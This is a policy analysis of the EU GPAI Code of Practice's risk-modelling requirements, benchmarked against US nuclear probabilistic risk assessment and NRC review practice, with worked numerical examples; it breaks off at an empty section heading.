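# Risk modelling requirements in nuclear, aviation and medical device regulation as benchmarks for AI

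## What the EU Code requires of AI risk modelling, and the terms for comparing it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the European Union's voluntary guide to help companies comply with parts of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market are called providers. The Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. For each such risk, a provider has to build a risk model, which is a structured account, with or without numbers, of the pathways from a source of possible harm to the harm itself.

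Measure 3.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the standard for that account by requiring providers to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The measure sets a level of quality but doesn't indicate what kind of method could reach it, and it gives no examples. Other measures in the chapter are more specific. Measure 3.2 lists eight kinds of model evaluation, Measure 3.4 gives three sample formats for a risk estimate, and Measure 3.5 lists eleven ways of monitoring a model after release.

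The legal duty behind the measure comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. Paragraph 1(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, obliges providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Paragraph 1(b), which obliges them to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, does not contain this phrase. The Code extends the state-of-the-art requirement to risk modelling, but not the Act's accompanying requirement for standardised protocols.

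According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission is reviewing this threshold.

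Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it must argue that its own means of compliance are adequate, and the Commission assesses the argument. The Code informs that assessment, so the standard in Measure 3.3 has some influence even on companies that haven't signed.

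### From scenario to justification

The Code requires every provider to work through four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Providers add any other systemic risks they find under Measure 2.1. Zacherl (2025), one of the vice-chairs of the drafting, put the complete text online in *Code of Practice*.

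Measure 2.2 then calls for scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail for each risk. The Code's glossary adds only that a scenario is one in which a systemic risk might materialise. The choice of scenario affects testing, because Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the misusers in the scenario could. A provider whose cyber scenario involves a lone amateur can therefore put less effort into testing than one whose scenario involves a ransomware gang with its own engineers.

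Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling to use state-of-the-art methods, build on the scenarios, and take into account what the provider has learned while identifying and analysing the risk. This information includes literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, evaluations of the model, and monitoring of earlier releases. For the ransomware gang, the analyst might trace how it gets access to the model, bypasses its refusals, obtains a working exploit, breaks into a hospital network, and takes the network down. The Code does not specify how finely to divide that path, whether each step needs its own evidence, or how to treat two steps that tend to succeed or fail together.

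Under Measure 3.4, a provider must use the model to estimate "the probability and severity of harm". It must again use at least state-of-the-art methods, and here it must also take serious incidents into account. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The European Commission's text gives as examples a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a cell in a matrix ("probability: unlikely" against "impact: high"), and a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros. A single word therefore appears to be enough. The measure does not settle whether a state-of-the-art estimation method can produce only a single word if others at the forefront are producing probability distributions.

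The provider then compares the result with its own acceptance criteria under Measure 4.1. For the four specified risks these must include tiers, which the provider defines in terms of what the model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level that the model has reached. The provider applies them with a safety margin, which has to allow for three sources of error:

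- the source of the risk may change, for instance because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment may be off, because evaluators drew out too little or because similar assessments proved inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards may fail, because someone circumvents or disables them.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. If the risks are not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the provider from going ahead until it has made them acceptable.

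Under Measure 4.1, tiers must be based on capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates. A provider could therefore set a tier at, say, the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software, test for that ability, and give the estimate from Measure 3.4 little weight in deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It cannot ignore the modelling altogether, since that decision must take it into account. The provider must also justify how using the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable, which seems hard to do without explaining how a capability leads to harm, and a capability score alone does not explain that. Risk modelling ought to provide the explanation, though the Code does not explicitly say that it must.

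Finally, a provider must be able to defend its choice of method. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep track of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method wherever it relies on that choice to comply. It need not keep these reasons in one place and may compile them when the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, requests them. The measure also requires providers to retain documentation for ten years, but this rule directly follows a different list (architecture, integration, evaluations, safeguards), and the text does not make clear whether it also covers the reasons for choosing a modelling method.

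### What reaches the AI Office unasked

Under Commitment 7, a provider sends the AI Office a Model Report for each model. The one line on modelling in Measure 7.3 requires the report to include "a description of the results" of the modelling, but the report does not have to describe the method.

The same list in the European Commission's text requires more detail about model evaluations. The provider must give all relevant results, how it ran and scored the tests, the techniques it used to draw out the model's abilities, comparisons with human performance where they apply, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office could begin to check an evaluation from that. For a risk model, it would have the conclusions, the probability and severity estimates, and the provider's assumptions about how people will use the AI model. Measure 7.2 adds the provider's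 overall argument that the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would stop holding. This is useful because it at least commits the provider to saying what would prove it wrong. To see why the provider chose one modelling method over another, the AI Office would have to request the file under Measure 10.1.

The rules on timing and updates also give less weight to risk modelling than to model evaluation. A provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report, which need not contain the modelling results. Zacherl's copy of Measure 7.6 lists material improvements in "the state of the art of model evaluation methods" as one ground for updating a report. It does not name better risk modelling methods, although a general clause covers anything that suggests the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

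In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI found that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion, and that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Code has an entire appendix on evaluations but only three short clauses on risk models, so risk models are unlikely to be easier to compare.

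### The glossary's ladder

The Code defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. It notes that this is often called threat modelling, but avoids that name because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The definition would allow a flowchart, a fault tree (a diagram that works backward from a failure to its causes) or a carefully argued memo, but it excludes a score without an explanation of how the risk could materialise.

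Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those that best assess and mitigate such risks at a given time. State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". So there is a ladder, and Measure 3.3 puts the provider on the upper rung. (ISO 14971, the medical device standard, uses "state of the art" in a different sense.)

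Taken literally, this means that if every large provider modelled cyber risk in the same way and all agreed that no one did it better, their method would be best practice but would still fall short of Measure 3.3. The group whose agreement counts is also small. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under it. A recital relaxes the requirement slightly by allowing a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

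The definition mostly places the state of the art above whatever providers accept and gives very little detail about what it involves. Where accepted practice is thin, a method could go beyond it and still be poor. The reference to the forefront of research counts against accepting such a method, because a provider can't simply measure itself against its competitors. But it also assumes that someone can tell where the forefront lies, and who gets to do so is in dispute.

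### Enforcement since August 2026

The phrase had little force in the first year, because the AI Office had announced that it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now request technical documentation from model providers, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Article 101 of the Act caps those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

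The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes safety requests about model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, but none about risk modelling. The Commission can ask about risk modelling, since Article 91 covers any information it needs to check compliance with Article 55.

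Later guidance has also addressed the measures around Measure 3.3. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed Measure 3.5 on 17 July 2026. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office said there that analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring and feeds into the systemic risk assessment. This affects modelling indirectly, because monitoring data is one of the inputs Measure 3.3 requires. The European Commission's workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers who may test a model. None of this guidance specifies which modelling methods would be acceptable.

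The nearest thing to a template is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October. It concerns Commitment 8, on who inside a company answers for systemic risk, but its approach can also be applied to risk modelling. It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, then shows how the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with implementation priorities and a checklist. If other industries can help to explain what "clear responsibilities" means, they may also help to explain "state-of-the-art risk modelling".

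### A pan of frying oil

Comparing industries requires a common vocabulary. When someone fries food, the oil in the pan is the **hazard**, the source of possible harm. A **hazardous situation** arises when the cook leaves the pan on a lit burner with people at home. The **harm** is any resulting burn or damage to the kitchen. In the cyber scenario above, the model's ability to write exploits is the hazard, the gang's access to it creates the hazardous situation, and the injury to patients is the harm.

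Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who worked on reactor risk, proposed in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that a risk is the full set of answers to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? How bad is it if it does happen? They wrote this as a set of triplets,

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩},

where each sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequence. In practice that is a table with one row per scenario.

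In the kitchen example, with invented numbers, the cook deep-fries 50 times a year and leaves the pan unattended one time in 100, or 0.5 times a year. One unattended pan in 50 catches fire, so there are 0.01 fires a year. The smoke alarm works in nine fires out of ten. When it sounds, the cook smothers the flames nine times out of ten and otherwise throws water on the burning oil, which makes the fire much worse.

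| Scenario | Frequency per year | Damage | Frequency × damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm sounds, cook smothers the fire | 0.0081 | €500 | €4 |
| Alarm sounds, cook throws water | 0.0009 | €20,000 and burns | €18 |
| Alarm silent, kitchen burns out | 0.0010 | €50,000, possible deaths | €50 |

Typical fires, in the first row, account for 81% of the fires but about 6% of the expected cost, while fires in which the alarm stays silent account for a tenth of the fires and over two thirds of the cost. An analyst who modelled only the typical fire, however precisely, would have missed most of the risk.

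Kaplan and Garrick objected to adding up the last column and calling the risk €72 a year. A draughty window may also cost a household €72 a year in heating, but nobody would regard the two as equivalent. Multiplying likelihood by damage hides the difference between a rare disaster and a small, regular loss, which a regulator of rare disasters needs to see. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Code's steps match the three questions fairly well, with scenarios and modelling addressing the first and estimation the other two.

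A **frequency** is a count per unit of exposure, such as fires per year, and can be greater than one (the cook fries 50 times a year). A **probability** lies between zero and one. At 0.01 fires a year, the household can expect 0.2 fires over twenty years, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, if fires occur independently at a constant rate. A percentage therefore means little without a period. The Code's sample quantitative estimate pairs "X-Y%" with a range of euros but gives no period or exposure. Two providers could both report 1%, one per year and the other over the life of the model, and both would match the sample.

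Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency, which one could in principle count, from probability, which they used for a degree of confidence. The figure of one fire per 50 unattended pans is a guess. A more honest statement might be "90% confident that it lies between one in 200 and one in 10", which puts the fire frequency anywhere from once in 400 years to once in 20. A fire service could narrow that range greatly by logging both the fires and the unattended pans across many thousands of similar kitchens. Such a log is a **failure record**, which gives counts of failures together with the hours, demands or uses over which they occurred, for a stable population of similar items. Data on use from a stable population are harder to obtain than counts of failures, but a frequency can't be calculated from a list of fires alone.

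Everything so far is **probabilistic analysis**, which estimates how often events happen. **Deterministic analysis** assumes that a bad event happens, without estimating how often, and checks whether the safeguards hold. A fire inspector might assume that the pan is burning, the alarm is dead and everyone is asleep, and check whether the kitchen door holds back the fire long enough for people to get out. The inspector needs no failure record for this, only a list of bad events and pessimistic assumptions. But the inspector won't examine a danger that is missing from the list, and a design can pass every test on the list while some combination of small, ordinary faults causes most of the actual fires. Probabilistic analysis can find such combinations, provided that the analyst thought of the scenario and the numbers are reasonably reliable.

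The Code has both probabilistic and deterministic elements. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability, which can be expressed in words. A capability tier under Measure 4.1 is closer to a deterministic requirement, because a model that has a given capability must have certain safeguards in place, however often anyone may try to misuse it.

### Three ways to write a rule about modelling

A regulator who wants good risk models can require a specific method. For the kitchen, the rule might be "use this checklist and this diagram". Compliance is then easy to check, results are comparable, and small firms know what to do. But the rule becomes outdated when the method does, and it can force people to use the method where its assumptions don't hold.

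She can instead state the properties that any method must have. For example, it must cover every source of ignition, list its assumptions, and be repeatable by a second analyst. New methods can then qualify without a change in the rule, but someone with expertise and access to the work has to judge whether a given analysis has those properties.

Or she can set a required result, such as fewer than one serious fire per thousand kitchens a year, and let the applicant decide how to achieve it. This gives the applicant the most freedom and is closest to what the public cares about, but it works only as well as people can check whether the figure is true. Where failure records are poor, an applicant who knows the target can adjust uncertain inputs until the total falls below it, perhaps without noticing.

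The Code uses the first two approaches elsewhere in the same chapter. For security, it names specific measures, such as encryption of at least 256 bits for stored model parameters, and lets a provider depart from them if its alternative meets the same objective. For evaluations, it requires three properties: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It defines each one and gives examples of how to demonstrate it. The Code does not set a numerical target for the level of systemic risk anywhere, and each provider writes its own risk tiers. For risk modelling, the Code takes the second approach but in less detail. It requires the process to be structured, specify pathways and use certain inputs, and beyond that only to be "state of the art".

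The nuclear, aviation and medical device industries are useful comparisons because each has had to settle the same matter in more detail, under regulators who could refuse an application. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to count, so analysts calculate their frequency from the failures of parts and people, and US regulation has a procedure for deciding when a new way of calculating is acceptable. For aircraft systems, the rules set a numerical limit on how often a failure may occur, depending on its severity. The software on board, which has no failure rate in the usual sense, goes through a separate process. For medical devices, a single standard, ISO 14971, covers products with little in common and leaves each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, roughly as Measure 4.1 does for AI providers.

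## Building a reactor risk model and getting it accepted

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Pumps have to keep water moving past the fuel, or the fuel overheats and melts. Such accidents are too rare to count, so analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate their frequency from events they can count, such as power cuts and pumps that fail to start.

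The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates US reactors. Its main document on risk models is *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3. It covers light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Under its definition, a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) must describe the scenarios that lead to harm and give their frequencies, whereas the EU Code's definition of a risk model requires no numbers.

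### From a power cut to a melted core

The analyst starts by listing initiating events, the disturbances that could damage the core if nothing stopped them, such as a pipe break, a cable room fire or a grid failure. The NRC's list of hazards to consider includes earthquakes, avalanches, droughts and mussels that clog the water intake. An analyst may leave a hazard out of the detailed model only on stated grounds, for example if a deliberately pessimistic calculation puts the resulting core damage frequency below one in a million per year. The guide excludes sabotage and other malicious acts from the human failures the model must cover. Much of the risk from AI models comes from deliberate misuse, so the reactor method is less useful for that risk.

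For each initiating event, the analyst works out the minimum equipment needed to prevent core damage, then draws an event tree. This diagram starts at the initiating event and forks at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure.

Take a power cut, with invented numbers. The plant loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and either can run the cooling pumps alone. Each fails on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it. If both fail, batteries give the crew a few hours to restore power, and in one case out of ten they don't manage it in time. If the generators fail independently of each other, the frequency of core damage by this route is

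0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

or about once in 830,000 years.

The probability that both generators fail comes from a fault tree, which works backward from that failure to its causes. Suppose that each generator can fail because of its own parts (a for the first, b for the second) or because the fuel tank they share is empty (f). In the algebra of fault trees, multiplication means "and" and addition means "or", so both generators fail when

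(a + f)(b + f) = ab + af + fb + f = ab + f.

The two middle terms drop out because an empty tank alone is enough to cause the failure, with or without a broken part. The remaining terms are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the system to fail. One contains two failures and the other only one, even though the plant has two generators.

Real models produce very large numbers of cut sets, and software discards the least likely. The NRC expects the analyst to set the cut-off so low that lowering it further would not change the total.

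A shared fuel tank appears on the plant's drawings. Other shared causes are harder to see. A mechanic may have set up both generators wrongly in the same week, or both may contain a part from the same faulty batch. These are common-cause failures, and the analyst adds them to the fault tree as an event of their own. The simplest method assigns a fixed share of each generator's failures to causes that disable both. With a share of 5%, and leaving the fuel tank aside:

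- a shared cause disables both with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001;
- both fail separately with probability (0.95 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.00036.

Together these give 0.00136, where independence gave 0.0004. The event tree then has three outcomes.

| After the grid fails | Per year, if the generators fail independently | Per year, if 5% of failures share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one generator runs | 0.03 | 0.03 |
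| Both fail, power returns in time | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both fail, power returns too late, core damage | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The frequency of core damage has more than tripled, and the shared cause accounts for nearly three quarters of it. Adding a third generator of the same kind would only lower the frequency from 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ if the shared cause disables all three, whereas it would cut the frequency by a factor of 50 if the generators failed independently. The NRC therefore expects system models to include common-cause failures. An AI provider could also wrongly assume independence by multiplying the probabilities of steps that tend to succeed or fail together.

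Two standard measures show which events matter most. The first is the share of the total frequency that comes from cut sets containing the event. The second is the factor by which the total would rise if the event were certain to happen. The NRC treats an event as significant if the first exceeds 0.5% or the second exceeds 2. In this small model, the shared cause scores 73% on the first measure and over 700 on the second. The separate failure of one generator scores 27% and about 15.

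### Core damage, release and consequences

The model so far is a Level 1 PRA, which ends at core damage. Level 2 follows the accident into the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and estimates how much radioactive material escapes and when. Level 3 adds the weather, the population and the evacuation, and estimates doses, deaths and contaminated land.

If the containment fails early in one in ten of these power-cut accidents, the frequency of a large early release is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year. "Early" means before emergency measures outside the plant take effect, so people nearby could receive doses that harm them quickly.

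US regulation of operating reactors mostly relies on Level 1 and a limited part of Level 2. The NRC uses core damage frequency and large early release frequency as substitutes for the risks of delayed and early deaths, respectively, so analysts don't have to predict the wind or how people would evacuate. But neither measures how many people would be harmed, and each is useful only while it remains linked to deaths and injuries. An AI developer who measures a dangerous capability as a substitute for harm makes a similar choice, with less evidence that the two are linked.

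### A standard, a review and a regulator

Nobody can tell from a figure like 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ whether the model behind it is any good. The NRC has chosen to rely largely on others to judge this, rather than examine every model in depth itself. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* describes a process with three parts. NRC staff publish their position on what an acceptable PRA contains. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), two professional societies, publish a standard with detailed requirements. Independent peer reviewers then check the plant's PRA against the standard. NRC staff can then concentrate on the main assumptions and the problems the reviewers found.

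The NRC judges a PRA by its scope, its technical elements, its level of detail and how closely it represents the actual plant. A Level 1 PRA must have seven elements, including the analysis of initiating events, systems and human errors. If the plant already exists, analysts must also walk through it to check that the equipment matches the documents.

The standard sets out what an acceptable analysis should include but leaves open how to meet its requirements. NRC staff reviewed each requirement and recorded no objection, clarified ambiguous wording, or added a qualification to resolve a technical concern. An owner who follows the standard has to follow these clarifications and qualifications too.

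None of this is compulsory. The NRC calls the guide "one approach acceptable" to its staff, and an applicant may use another if it provides a sufficient basis for the NRC's decision. The EU Code formally has much the same status for an AI provider. Unlike an AI provider, though, a reactor owner who follows the guide can read in advance, in considerable detail, what the staff will accept. An owner who uses another approach can expect a deeper review.

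### A requirement about earthquakes and human error

The ASME/ANS standard has two layers of requirements. Each high-level requirement sets a general objective, and several supporting requirements set the minimum needed to meet it. One supporting requirement, SPR-D3, covers mistakes by plant staff after an earthquake. It comes from an alternative set of earthquake requirements that ASME and ANS published in 2017.

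SPR-D3 requires the analyst to calculate the probability of each human failure in the model, taking the effects of the earthquake into account. For example, an operator may have to walk to the generator building and start a diesel by hand. The analyst may already have an error probability for this task in an ordinary power cut, but after an earthquake the operator may have more to do and be under more stress, debris may block the way, and the building may be dangerous to enter. The NRC staff added two items to the list of effects: whether the signals that prompt the operator to act are still available, and dependence, such as one mistake making the next more likely.

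Many supporting requirements come in more than one capability category. Category I is the minimum, and Category II corresponds to what the NRC calls current good practice. The categories differ in how detailed and realistic the analysis is, and in how far it uses data from the plant itself instead of generic data. SPR-D3 lists the same earthquake effects for both categories. The difference is whether the analyst has to apply the general rules on human error, found elsewhere in the standard, at Category I or Category II.

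Under the next requirement, SPR-D4, analysts had to "estimate" how long important actions take and how much time is available. The NRC staff objected that this verb let analysts rely on judgement alone, and changed it to "determine". To determine these times, analysts have to use walk-throughs or talk-throughs with plant personnel, simulator observations, or calculations of how the reactor heats up. For less important actions, reviewing the procedures with plant personnel is enough to confirm the timing.

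The NRC expects Category II to be sufficient for most purposes, though some decisions require less and others require more. For example, industry models don't normally include pipe failures, but an owner who wants to change pipe inspections at the plant has to include them.

Outsiders can also test whether a practice meets the definition of current good practice. It must be widely accepted and used throughout the industry, publicly available analyses must have shown it to be technically acceptable, and the NRC must accept it. Under the EU Code, a practice needs only acceptance among providers to count as best practice.

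### What peer reviewers record

Reviewers may not assess work that they or their current supervisor did or supervised. The NRC also wants them to have experience doing the kind of analysis they review. They check whether the owner chose suitable methods and applied them correctly, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether the results look plausible compared with those of similar plants.

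A PRA can meet a requirement despite a missed instance. For example, reviewers can treat the requirement to define component boundaries as met if the analysts defined most of them properly and overlooked two, but not if they defined none. In both cases the owner has to correct the faults, or show that they don't matter for the decision, and document them.

The reviewers write up their results as "facts and observations". Some concern only missing documentation. The serious ones, called findings, may mean that the PRA does not meet a requirement. In the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2020), committee member Dennis Bley remarked that a completed review leaves "a pretty healthy catalogue of things that could be beefed up". NRC staff replied that the owner submits the findings with each application and explains how it dealt with them. The staff then judge those explanations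 only for that application, because a flaw in the fire model may matter far more to one decision than to another.

An owner can also have a finding closed if a separate independent team examines the correction and decides that it resolves the problem. The owner no longer has to submit a closed finding. This procedure is fairly new, and a working group of the NRC (2014) found explicit guidance only on how to use reviews in an application, not on closing findings. The standard still does not require owners to close every finding before they use an ordinary PRA, but they have to submit each open finding with an evaluation of how it affects the decision.

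The arrangement saves the NRC work, but the industry runs the reviews, and its members have an interest in the results. The rules on independence reduce this problem, and the NRC may observe how findings are closed or audit the reports. For AI, a similar scheme would need enough people who have built such risk models and don't work for the provider whose model is under review.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

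Two competent analysts can meet the standard and still get different results. The NRC therefore asks owners to identify key assumptions, meaning those that could affect a result used in the decision. A key source of uncertainty is an issue for which experts have no agreed method and where the choice of method could influence the decision.

The 5% share of common-cause failures is an obvious candidate for a sensitivity study. The frequency of core damage from the power cut would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year if the share were 1%, and 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year if it were 10%. The study reports such results so that the regulator can see how much the estimate depends on the chosen share.

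The NRC expects owners to vary assumptions in logical combinations as well as one at a time. For example, raising the assumed chance of restoring power too late from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a result of 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Combining that change with a 10% share of common-cause failures gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is above one in 100,000 per year, although each change alone leaves the result below that level. Further sensitivity studies may be unnecessary if the owner's assumption follows a method that the NRC has already accepted for the purpose.

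The owner has to keep enough documentation for others to reproduce the results, including the methods, data sources, assumptions and reasons. A smaller set goes to the NRC with an application. The NRC wants it to contain:

- a summary of the method;
- the key assumptions, with the peer reviewers' opinion of them;
- any requirements that the PRA does not meet, with a study showing that this doesn't affect the significant results;
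- changes at the plant that the model does not yet reflect.

An AI provider's Model Report needs neither the method nor an outside reviewer's opinion of the assumptions.

### Maintenance, upgrades and the four-year rule

A risk model becomes outdated as the plant changes and experience accumulates. The NRC divides revisions into upgrades and maintenance, and only upgrades need a new peer review. An upgrade applies a method that the plant's reviewed PRA has not used before, uses a familiar method in a different context, or triggers requirements that were not relevant before. Any other change is maintenance. Adding the plant's first fire model is an upgrade, while changing a generator's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.018 after a year of good test results would normally be maintenance. Maintenance needs no new review because reviewers have already seen the owner use the existing methods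 competently.

Section 50.71(h) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) also sets a timetable for plants with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. By the time they first load fuel, licence holders must have a Level 1 and Level 2 PRA covering the initiating events and operating modes for which NRC-endorsed standards existed one year before the scheduled loading date. They must then upgrade the PRA every four years until the plant closes permanently, each time using the standards in effect a year earlier. When they apply to renew the licence, the PRA must cover all operating modes and all initiating events, whether or not a standard exists.

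The standards change over time, but this fixes the date that determines which ones count. The owner can look up which standards applied a year before the deadline, and the regulator can check. Measure 3.3 of the EU Code has no such date.

Most US reactors have older licences that this rule does not cover. Their owners mainly use PRA voluntarily, to support requests for more flexible rules. That gives them a reason to maintain a good model even where no law requires one.

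### When the method is new

A standard based on established practice is hard to apply to new methods. The 2009 edition of the ASME/ANS standard did not define the term "newly developed method" and had no technical requirements for judging such methods. *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody, 2020) reports that this gap made the NRC's reviews of fire protection applications less efficient and reduced the staff's confidence in peer review. Some licences let owners calculate how long equipment may stay out of service. As a stopgap, the staff added a condition to these licences that required the NRC's prior approval for any change to a PRA method outside the approved limits.

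Revision 3 replaced this with a general procedure from the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body, in PWROG-19027-NP. Westinghouse (2020) records that the owners' groups worked out the definitions and requirements in joint workshops with the industry's trade body, the standards committee and the NRC, and that three trial reviews shaped the final wording. The PWR Owners Group's *Newly Developed Method Peer Review Pilot* (2020) covers one of the tested methods, a set of criteria for when a model can leave out the loss of cooling in equipment rooms.

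A method counts as new if it was developed separately from current practice or if it fundamentally changes an existing method. A change is fundamental if it affects the technical basis (such as the data and assumptions) and the tools (such as the equations). A method used for decades in another industry, such as aviation, is still new to the NRC if nobody has used it to meet the requirements for a reactor PRA.

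The new method must meet six high-level requirements, which broadly cover its purpose and scope, its scientific and engineering basis, its data, its uncertainties, its results and its documentation. Gilbertson and colleagues count 21 supporting requirements under these six. The documentation has to describe the method's limitations and equations and explain why the developers chose their data. Most of these requirements would make sense for any method. A method for estimating how much an AI model helps an attacker could meet or fail them even without a long record of past attacks.

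Two reviews follow. The first checks whether the method is sound, regardless of any plant. Its reviewers need enough experience to understand the method thoroughly and must examine the supporting material in detail instead of sampling it. The second checks whether a particular owner has applied the method correctly. The rule on findings is also stricter than for an ordinary PRA. Under NRC-endorsed guidance, an owner can't use the method in a licensing application while any finding from the first review remains open. An owner that can't get a finding closed may ask the NRC to judge the method directly. The NRC also receives a summary of the first review.

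The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, keeps a public register of such methods. EPRI's *Level 1 General PRA Methods* includes a December 2019 entry for a method that turns raw performance data on emergency diesel generators into reliability figures. The method removes some of the pessimism in the usual failure rates. The register classes it as new and lists its peer review as in progress.

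The diesel example above shows why such a method needs checking. If the method lowered each generator's estimated failure probability from 0.02 to 0.015, the calculated frequency of core damage would fall from 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, with no change to the plant. The lower figure may be more accurate, but the owner would benefit from it even if it were not.

Written requirements can still be too vague to settle whether a submission is adequate. For analyses of the probability that metal parts crack, EPRI proposed the minimum that owners should submit to the regulator. According to the NRC's *Preparing Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Submittals* (2025), owners claimed to have followed the proposal, but NRC staff found some of its requirements unclear, with no precise guidance on what to do when the minimum was not enough. Reviews became inefficient and their outcomes uncertain,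 and the NRC wrote its own guide. Specialists in a well-established field had this trouble with a list of minimum contents, so the term "state-of-the-art" on its own is unlikely to work better.

### How much extra risk the NRC allows

A model that passes all of this is acceptable, but the risk it estimates may not be. For permanent changes to an existing plant, Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives figures for judging that risk, expressed per reactor per year.

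| Measure | Very small increase, normally acceptable | Small increase, acceptable only if the total is low | Normally too large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core damage frequency | Below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, with a total below 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |
| Large early release frequency | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, with a total below 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ |

Suppose the owner wants to test the diesel generators less often, and expects each one's failure probability to rise from 0.02 to 0.025 as a result. If the model assumes independent failures, the frequency of core damage rises by 0.7 × 10⁻⁶, which counts as very small. If the model instead assumes that 5% of failures share a cause, the same change adds 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which puts the request in the next column, where the plant's total risk matters. A real application would also have to add the effects on every other accident sequence, including those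 started by fires and earthquakes.

The figures are guidelines and don't decide a case alone. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the change should also comply with existing rules, preserve safety margins and maintain defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on one another. The owner has to monitor the results afterwards. This approach follows a 1995 NRC policy statement. As the NRC quotes it, PRA use should increase as far as methods and data allow, and "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach".

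In the diesel example, the deterministic rule is that the plant's emergency power supply must still work after any single failure. The rule requires a backup even if the owner calculates that the first generator is so reliable that a second would barely reduce risk. This protects the plant if the calculation is wrong, for instance because the analyst overlooked something. But the PRA showed that a shared cause is the main danger once the plant has two generators, which the rule alone would not have shown.

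### The international guide and changes since 2020

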